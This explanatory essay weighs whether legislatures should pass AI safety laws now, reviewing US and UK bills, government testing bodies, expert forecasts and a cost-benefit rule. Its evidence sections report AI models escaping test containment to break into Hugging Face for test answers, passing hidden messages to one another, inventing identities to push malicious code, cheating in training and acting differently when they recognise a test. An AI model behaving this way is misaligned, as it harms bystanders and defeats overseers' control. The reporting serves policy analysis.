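# Should governments legislate on AI safety now, and how closely should they work with AI developers?

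## The two decisions and where the law stands

AI safety legislation aims to prevent severe harm from the most advanced AI systems. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have such laws. The US Congress and the UK Parliament have not passed one, though members of both have introduced bills, and both governments depend largely on developers' consent to examine their systems. Legislators there face two decisions. The first is whether the subject deserves legislative time now, ahead of other business. The second is how closely to work with the companies that build the systems, since those companies know the most about them and have the most to gain or lose from the rules.

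### What the terms cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws need a more precise definition, so legislators usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can count before anyone knows what the model can do. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bipartisan bill on the subject in Congress, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Such a model becomes a frontier model once its training, including later fine-tuning, has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Computation measures danger only indirectly, and as training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. However, the bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower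 it.

Frontier developers are companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The bill sorts these companies by size. Its top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

AI safety here means preventing severe harm from advanced AI, whether the cause is misuse, accident or loss of human control. The bill's nearest equivalent is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight,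 or evading the control of its developer or user. Politicians also use "AI safety" for issues such as children's chatbots and deepfakes, which have their own bills and are not covered here.

### Statutes, regulations, orders and promises

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce, and it normally sets the penalty for breaking it. The draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day and let federal and state attorneys general seek court orders against a developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, is the lead sponsor of both texts.

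A regulation is a rule that a government agency writes under a power that a statute gives it. It binds companies as the statute does, but the agency can revise it without a new vote of the legislature, and a court can strike it down if the agency has exceeded its power. The bill before the US House of Representatives divides the work in this way. Congress would require large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for managing severe risks. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would then have 180 days to issue regulations on the minimum that a framework must contain, and would review them at least once a year. (The EU uses the word differently. An EU "regulation", such as the AI Act, is a law that the Union's own legislature passes, and it counts as a statute here.)

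An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, and the next president can revoke it. Officials who ignore it answer to the president, but a company is bound only if an existing statute gives an agency power over it. President Trump signed an order on frontier AI and national security on 2 June 2026, and OpenAI later agreed to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models for about two weeks while the government ran extra tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted". By contrast, the Commerce Department did not need Anthropic's agreement when it imposed export controls on the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, because those controls rest on statute. The administration lifted them around the start of July.

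A voluntary agreement is a developer's promise to a government. No law requires it, and a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and official displeasure but no legal penalty. The accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed with Trump in September is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

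### How a bill gets time

Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills in each two-year term and pass few of them. Giving a bill "legislative priority" means committing scarce resources to it: lawyers and advisers who can draft workable text, days of committee hearings, and time for debate and votes on the floor.

In the House, a bill goes first to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full House. The majority party's leaders then choose which bills come to the floor. A contested bill normally goes through the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate. Leaders can bring a popular bill to the floor by a faster route, but it then needs two-thirds of the votes to pass.

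Permitting reform, meaning faster approval of energy and construction projects, shows that leaders in the outgoing Congress could give a bill they favoured months of preparation and also fast-track it. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce held 18 hearings and heard 81 expert witnesses, by its chairman's count in *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). The Senate's version cleared the House Rules Committee on 30 November, and Trump signed it three days later. Neenan (2026), in *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*, reported that Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, objected that this particular text had reached the floor without the usual hearings and markups.

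The House moved faster on the energy costs of data centres than on AI safety. On 16 September it voted 417 to 3 for a bill to keep those costs off household bills, which its leaders had fast-tracked, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. On the same day 107 Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, but Johnson was in no hurry. Scripps News' *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* reported that many members still did not fully understand AI or its possible threats, which made it hard to build support for any particular bill.

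In Britain the government controls most of the time in the House of Commons. It announces its main bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, and can usually rely on its majority to pass them. MPs outside the government can introduce private members' bills, but the Commons reserves only a few Fridays a session for these, and opponents can block them by talking until the time runs out. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday 13 November 2026. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the bill was unlikely to go much further without government backing, and the next King's Speech would come no earlier than late 2027. Ministers can add a bill mid-session, but they must then delay or drop other business.

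### The Great American AI Act in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 so that experts and the public could comment before they introduced it, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The 269-page draft covered rules for frontier models, cybersecurity, research funding, school curricula and worker training. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That could have left too little time to pass it, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills, each on one subject, and sent each to the committee that handles that subject.

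The less contentious parts moved first. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a package of ten AI bills. That count comes from the committee's own record, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*; Saxena counts eleven and dates them to July. Some of the bills, such as the NSF AI Education Act of 2025, are older than the draft. The bills mostly direct agencies to write voluntary guidelines and standards, as the legislative tracker Legis1 points out, so their easy approval is weak evidence that Congress would accept binding rules.

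One of the ten bills does matter for frontier models. It would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models under voluntary agreements. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that members backed the bill unanimously and put off settling the funding. Congress had given CAISI at most $10 million for 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and said the right figure would be clearer once the bill was ready for the floor.

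Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part that would bind developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require model reports, independent audits and incident reporting, among other duties, according to the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both sponsors sit on that committee, but neither could schedule a hearing because neither has a leadership role there, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By 17 September none of the bills had reached the House floor. In a conference speech that day, reported by Saxena's outlet, Obernolte told his audience to look for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined bill in December.

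The midterm elections of 3 November upset that timetable. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and the new Congress sits from 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Obernolte still hoped in late November to pass the summer's legislation before the deadline, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. Trahan has less reason to hurry. She is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable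 AI systems with little or no human involvement.

The bill's prospects are in some ways better than they were in the summer. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce. But it also has more competition, including a proposed ban on superintelligence and a bill that would require developers to keep a working shutdown switch. There is also still trouble over committees. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

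### The law in December 2026

The US government has no statute on the safety of frontier models. It has the June executive order, CAISI's testing by agreement and the September accord, and it can use older laws, such as export controls, where they apply. On 4 December the Associated Press reported no clear consensus in Congress on the core of a bill, or on whether it should override state law.

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have statutes on frontier safety. Illinois was the latest to enact one, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Trahan's office has said that the June draft would replace all three statutes with federal rules. Until Congress acts, more states may pass similar laws, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

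The UK has no general AI statute, and its government has not introduced a bill for one. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models but has no statutory powers over developers. According to the commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from the institute before release, as it was free to do.

The EU has the broadest binding law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties.

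### Two doubts

People on every side of this debate call themselves sceptics, but they often doubt different things. Regulatory scepticism is doubt that new rules would do more good than harm, and it bears on whether to legislate. It neither implies nor follows from scepticism of developers, which is doubt about what the companies say and bears on how far a government should rely on their advice and tests.

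Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for immediate legislation in line with what leading AI figures were saying, and has shown neither distrust of the developers nor scepticism about regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a law because she distrusts the companies. After a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, she argued that Congress had to act because he could not be trusted. Speaker Johnson's stated reason for caution was the need to keep an edge over China. This is scepticism about regulation, and it would apply even if every warning from the developers were true. Trump comes closest to holding both doubts. Scripps News reports that he called the warnings a hoax, and he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

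Yet Trump also encourages "self-policing", so he disbelieves the companies' warnings but accepts their assurances, which are what Warren objects to. A legislator who suspects developers of exaggerating the danger will want outside evidence before passing a law, while one who suspects them of hiding it will want a law that forces outside inspection. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. That may satisfy someone who distrusts developers, but someone who distrusts regulation can accept every warning and still expect a bad law to make things worse.

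## Judging whether the evidence justifies priority

The incidents that AI developers and the British government disclosed in the summer of 2026 did far less harm than the catastrophes the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent would do. The case for giving AI safety priority therefore rests on an inference from small events, tests and forecasts to a large harm that has not happened. Much of the evidence legislators would need to check that inference comes from the AI industry itself.

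### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release drove most of the activity. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on four other online services.

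The lasting damage appears small. Hugging Face found no sign that the models had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or services. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Anthropic found that its models had also reached the internet and compromised three organisations' systems. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that helped run the tests. The test environment had an internet connection that it should not have had, so the models could get online without escaping.

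AISI then found a similar problem in its own evaluations. It examined 122 and found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten, according to the Cypriot newspaper Philenews (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the rest. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and tried to persuade an open-source programmer to accept malicious code into popular software. The attempt failed, and AISI reported no harm.

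### Uncontrollable systems or poor engineering

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, mentioned the Hugging Face breach when they introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Lawmakers have cited the breach as evidence that AI systems can evade human control, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot".

Much of the record supports a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI made mistakes that could cause a company to lose control of much simpler software. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and the test instructed them to attack software. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the models rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. In late May, an internal team had seen models reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a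 related security problem on 5 July did not know that the models had also set up a way to pass messages to one another, and testing resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems.

Poor engineering does not explain why the models attacked bystanders once they were out. One model described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, and the attack went ahead. OpenAI also found that its models tried more elaborate kinds of cheating as training went on, and that the training rewarded them for it. AISI tested the question more directly by replaying its own incident. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, although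 the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their conduct had improved.

Both explanations probably hold for different parts of the event. Weak containment let the models out, and training had left them inclined to keep going. For a legislator, the breach is strong evidence that frontier models can break into a working company's systems. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capility is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) had quoted AISI's caution that its results did not show how models would perform against defended systems. The breach is much weaker evidence about the products that companies sell. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) pointed out that such operations are most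 feasible when developers remove the safeguards, as OpenAI and AISI both had. People also did not lose control permanently, since OpenAI noticed, stopped the tests and deactivated the research model.

An attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November raises a different problem, because people may have used AI as a tool. The department took services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and that there was no evidence of stolen personal data, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global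 AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he gave no breakdown. The increase could reflect more attacks or more victims looking for signs of AI, and "AI-assisted" could describe anything from a well-written email to an attack that a model ran by itself. Until investigators know which model the attackers used, if any, the case supports better cyber defences more than it supports duties on frontier developers.

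### The AISI letter

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day. Their central judgement in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They prefaced this with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

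Their main reason is that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) summarised the figures. In August, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither company had reached recursive self-improvement, but the directors argued that partial automation is already dangerous. If models produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check them, and any errors those models miss could carry over into the next generation.

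The letter also lists reasons this might not happen soon. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. The directors acknowledged that many of their statistics came from the developers' own assessments.

The most direct attempt to measure the speed-up has that same weakness. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved as much in the past year as they would earlier have done in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the estimate and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic's reason was that the details might help competitors,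 but even if that reason is sound, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

A rise from 1% to 26% also does not mean research is going 26% faster, because the tasks people still do may be the ones that limit its pace. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues start out more sceptical but reach a similar position. They find good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but much less evidence about how far such automation would speed up AI progress or create severe risks. They still favour some preparation, partly because they fear that a public backlash could otherwise produce worse laws.

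The letter gives a legislator good grounds for holding a hearing, or for a bill requiring companies to let someone check their figures. It gives much weaker grounds for banning a line of research, because its writers do not know when, or whether, the dangerous stage will arrive. They also warned that signs of self-improvement might become visible only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, so waiting for those signs carries a risk. Congress has less evidence from its own government. The American testing unit has about an eighth of AISI's budget, the Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

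### How far government tests can be trusted

AISI's recent warnings are more credible because it has also reported reassuring findings. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, found that safeguards were improving. Its testers had needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, in earlier models but needed several hours in later ones, though they still found one for every system. None of the models had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. However, the institute thought models were unlikely to manage it in real conditions and had no evidence of one trying unprompted.

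The Mythos 5 incident happened about seven months after the reassuring December findings. The July tests gave models internet access and removed their cyber safeguards, so the incident does not show that AI systems in general had become malicious in the meantime. But a committee that relied on the December findings the following summer would have been using out-of-date evidence.

AISI's measurements of cyber skill went out of date even faster. The institute tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and in May it reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded that trend. The two models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so the test was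 close to the limit of what it could measure.

Clean results from such tests deserve less weight than bad ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluations as a way to establish lower bounds on capability. A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, but one that fails may have been given poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. The paper also suggests that misuse by people may be easier to evaluate than a model acting on aims of its own. Similarly, the AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that what it calls cheating, where a model breaks the stated rules of a task or goes outside its scope, could become harder to detect as models improve. In another AISI experiment, published in April 2026, an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human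 operator. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

### Experts' probabilities

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Gaydio reported that Hubinger also said "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence built by AI itself. News reports that leave out this qualification make his estimate sound as if it were about today's products.

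Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, he estimated a 22% chance that humans would build AI systems that take over, but warned that his numbers were imprecise and changed from day to day.

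Many of their colleagues share the concern but don't put numbers on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a text that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed. They saw "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and said it was hard to predict how much automated research would speed up development. The signatories work close to the technology, and some will have seen results that their employers have not published. But they also share training, friends and reading, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently. Some of them also benefit if the public thinks their products are powerful, which is relevant to how governments should treat developers' advice.

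Forecasts of this kind are very hard to check. A weather forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" can be judged over hundreds of days, because it should rain on about a tenth of them. Human extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be scored this way. Waiting does not help much either. A legislator might start by giving equal credence to Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would only slightly favour the sceptic, because that outcome was 90% likely on Hubinger's view and 99.9% likely on the sceptic's. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, the legislator's credence should move from 50–50 to about 47–53.

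Consulting people with good forecasting records on easier questions has not resolved the disagreement over AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term political and economic questions. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) found that months of argument did little to bring the two groups' views closer. The estimates predate ChatGPT and would probably be different now, but they show how far careful people can disagree when they have the same information.

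Legislators can learn more from the near-term predictions that come with these warnings than from the probabilities. Coxon told the BBC that he expected a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027, some of them extremely severe. People can check that prediction at the end of 2027, although it would be easier to check if he had said how many incidents he expected and how severe they would be. A committee could ask each such witness what they expect within twelve months and what would change their mind. The probabilities show that well-informed people are seriously worried, but they are too unstable to use like accident rates in a cost-benefit calculation.

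### Warnings that ran ahead of events

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in plausible English, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company then released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, which is tiny by the field's current standards.

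Sceptics about regulation often cite this episode, with some justice. OpenAI's fear about GPT-2 turned out to be premature, and a law written around that model would have targeted a level of ability that soon became commonplace. However, OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution, and some of what it feared did happen later, with other tools. In October 2023, according to City AM's *No10*, somebody circulated a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, apparently berating a member of staff. The precedent is a good reason to ask for evidence about the specific harm a developer warns of, but it is weak evidence that the warnings of 2026 are wrong, since those cite intrusions that have taken place.

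Biology provides a more recent and much better controlled example. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or the internet alone on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences.

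AISI's December 2025 findings seem to show the opposite. AI made it almost five times more likely that a non-expert could write a workable plan for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute added that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The results differ partly because carrying out a plan, unlike writing one, takes practical skills that text conveys badly. The trial could also easily have missed a modest benefit, since so few people in either group finished. It tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since surpassed, and did not test how much those models would help someone who already had training.

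The trial gives legislators a strong reason to put less weight on how well models do on written tests. Companies and governments often report that a model beats PhD-level scientists on written questions, but this does not show that it would help an amateur do dangerous work. The trial's result may not hold for newer models, so a government that wants to know whether the risk has changed should pay to repeat the trial with current ones.

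### What voters are worried about

Politicians on both sides of the argument cite opinion polls. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In an NBC exit poll at the midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, as Lau and colleagues reported.

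The wording of each poll question limits what its figure can support. People may think AI is developing "too fast" because they worry about a job, a child's homework or extinction, and the AP-NORC question does not separate these reasons. The NBC question asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence could both have said yes. Only Quinnipiac asked about catastrophe. Its 73% combines people who are "very" and "somewhat" concerned, and people can easily express concern about human survival when a pollster raises the subject. They would not necessarily put AI ahead of health care or prices.

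The campaigns suggest that more immediate concerns carried greater weight. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favour safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly. So a legislator can fairly claim public support for doing something about AI. To claim a mandate for a law on catastrophic risk, they would need a poll in which people chose between such a law and other things Congress could do about AI.

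### Competition with present harms

Some campaigners and academics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. A biased system may reject someone for a job or a loan, a chatbot may harm a child, and a worker may lose an income. These critics see frontier safety as a distraction that suits companies that would rather discuss hypothetical machines than their current products.

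Experiments count against the objection that talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. This finding does not extend to legislative time, because a day that a committee spends on one bill is not available for another.

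In 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered AI's present and future harms together. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the risks it examined included discrimination, invasion of privacy and the difficulty of challenging a decision that a person may not know an AI system made. It also examined the spread of harm beyond human control, citing OpenAI's July incident. The committee recommended a single AI bill to cover all of these risks, with detailed guidance in codes of practice and a statutory oversight body that could investigate and penalise companies.

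The committee was able to treat these subjects together because several of them share a gap in British law, which mostly puts responsibility on the organisation that uses an AI system and little on the company that built it. The Equality Act covers those who provide services to the public, so it may not reach a developer that sells a biased model to an employer or a bank. The Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, and AISI has no powers over developers. A duty on developers to assess and reduce risks could help both rejected job applicants and potential victims of cyberattacks.

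This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. The committee's bill would also ban some uses of AI, including certain ways of inferring people's emotions, and would require prior approval for high-risk systems. Each could take months of argument, and a government short of time might drop the parts with the least organised support. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act had already split it up because they were short of time. Job loss also fits badly into such a bill. A developer can test its model for dangerous abilities and still put thousands of people out of work, and the remedies for that are changes to taxes, training and benefits.

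Congress, at least, has not yet put catastrophic risk ahead of other business. In September the House passed its bill on data-centre energy costs, then went into recess without voting on frontier safety.

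## Deciding whether to legislate now or wait

A legislator can accept that AI safety deserves attention and still want to wait. The evidence changes every few months, a bad statute is hard to repeal, and legislators will know more next year. But developers will keep building more capable models while legislators wait.

### Why the timing is hard

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can redirect it easily but does not know what effects it will have. Once the effects are plain, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) pairs this dilemma with the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions cannot change as fast as technology does.

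The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls its version of Collingridge's dilemma the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may pass useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, a dangerous ability may arrive suddenly and leave them no time to prepare. Collingridge's dilemma mostly concerns technologies that become entrenched gradually, as the car did, whereas the evidence dilemma allows for a jump in ability between one model and the next.

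In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the same difficulty from a developer's perspective. In 2023 and 2024 his company thought future models might help people make biological weapons or might act dangerously on their own, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He thinks a detailed law written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now says the risks have arrived, and he wants compulsory outside testing and a government power to block releases. He has a commercial interest in the rules, but his change of position shows how quickly a reasonable judgement about timing can become outdated.

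When a decision is hard to reverse and useful information is on its way, waiting has what economists call "option value". Suppose a government must choose between two safety tests and does not yet know which one detects dangerous models. If it writes the wrong one into law, companies will spend money on the wrong laboratories and staff, and the legislature will have to pass a second bill. Waiting a year might avoid both problems. But waiting may also allow harms that are irreversible. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download, and nobody can undo a mass-casualty attack. Legislators therefore have to weigh the mistakes that waiting would avoid against the harm it would allow.

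### A simple rule

One way to make that comparison is to legislate now if

d × (r × h × L − c) > W

Here d is the number of years waiting would delay protection, h is the chance of serious harm in any one year, and L is the size of that harm in money. r is the share of the harm that the law would prevent, c is the law's yearly cost, and W is the cost of the mistakes that waiting would avoid.

In a purely illustrative case, the legislature would delay for two years, a $1,000 billion harm has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and a law costing $1 billion a year would prevent 20% of that harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so the law would prevent $2 billion of harm a year, for a net benefit of $1 billion after its cost. Waiting two years would lose $2 billion, so the legislature should act now if W is less than that.

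| Assumptions | Harm prevented per year | After the law's cost | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1%, r = 20% | $2 billion | +$1 billion | +$2 billion |
| h = 0.1%, r = 20% | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| h = 1%, r = 5% | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion | −$1 billion |

The answer reverses if the yearly chance of harm is 0.1%, or if the law prevents only 5% of the harm. In either case, the law costs more than it saves, so the legislature should not pass it now, even if W is zero. It should pass it later only if waiting turns up evidence of a higher risk or a better design.

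A legislator who finds 1% and 0.1% equally believable should use the average, 0.55%. The law then gains $200 million over the two years, so acting now makes sense only if W is less than that. Well-informed forecasters differ by about as much as these two estimates, so the rule can't settle their disagreement, but they can use it to find which number they disagree about. Often that will be r, which has the weakest evidence because there is no record of catastrophes that AI laws have prevented or failed to prevent.

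The rule treats the yearly risk as constant, although models are improving quickly. It puts a monetary value on the harm, which makes little sense for human extinction, and it gives no extra weight to avoiding the very worst outcomes. It assumes that a law protects people from the day it passes, but regulators may need years to hire staff and write the details. It also ignores the information a law can produce. A duty to report incidents might prevent little harm directly but still give the next legislature much better estimates of h and r. Finally, the rule omits the chance that developers become richer and harder to regulate during the delay.

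### What economic models find

Economists have modelled this comparison more carefully. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's. The technology may cause a "disaster", such as mass unemployment or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, some industries that have already switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

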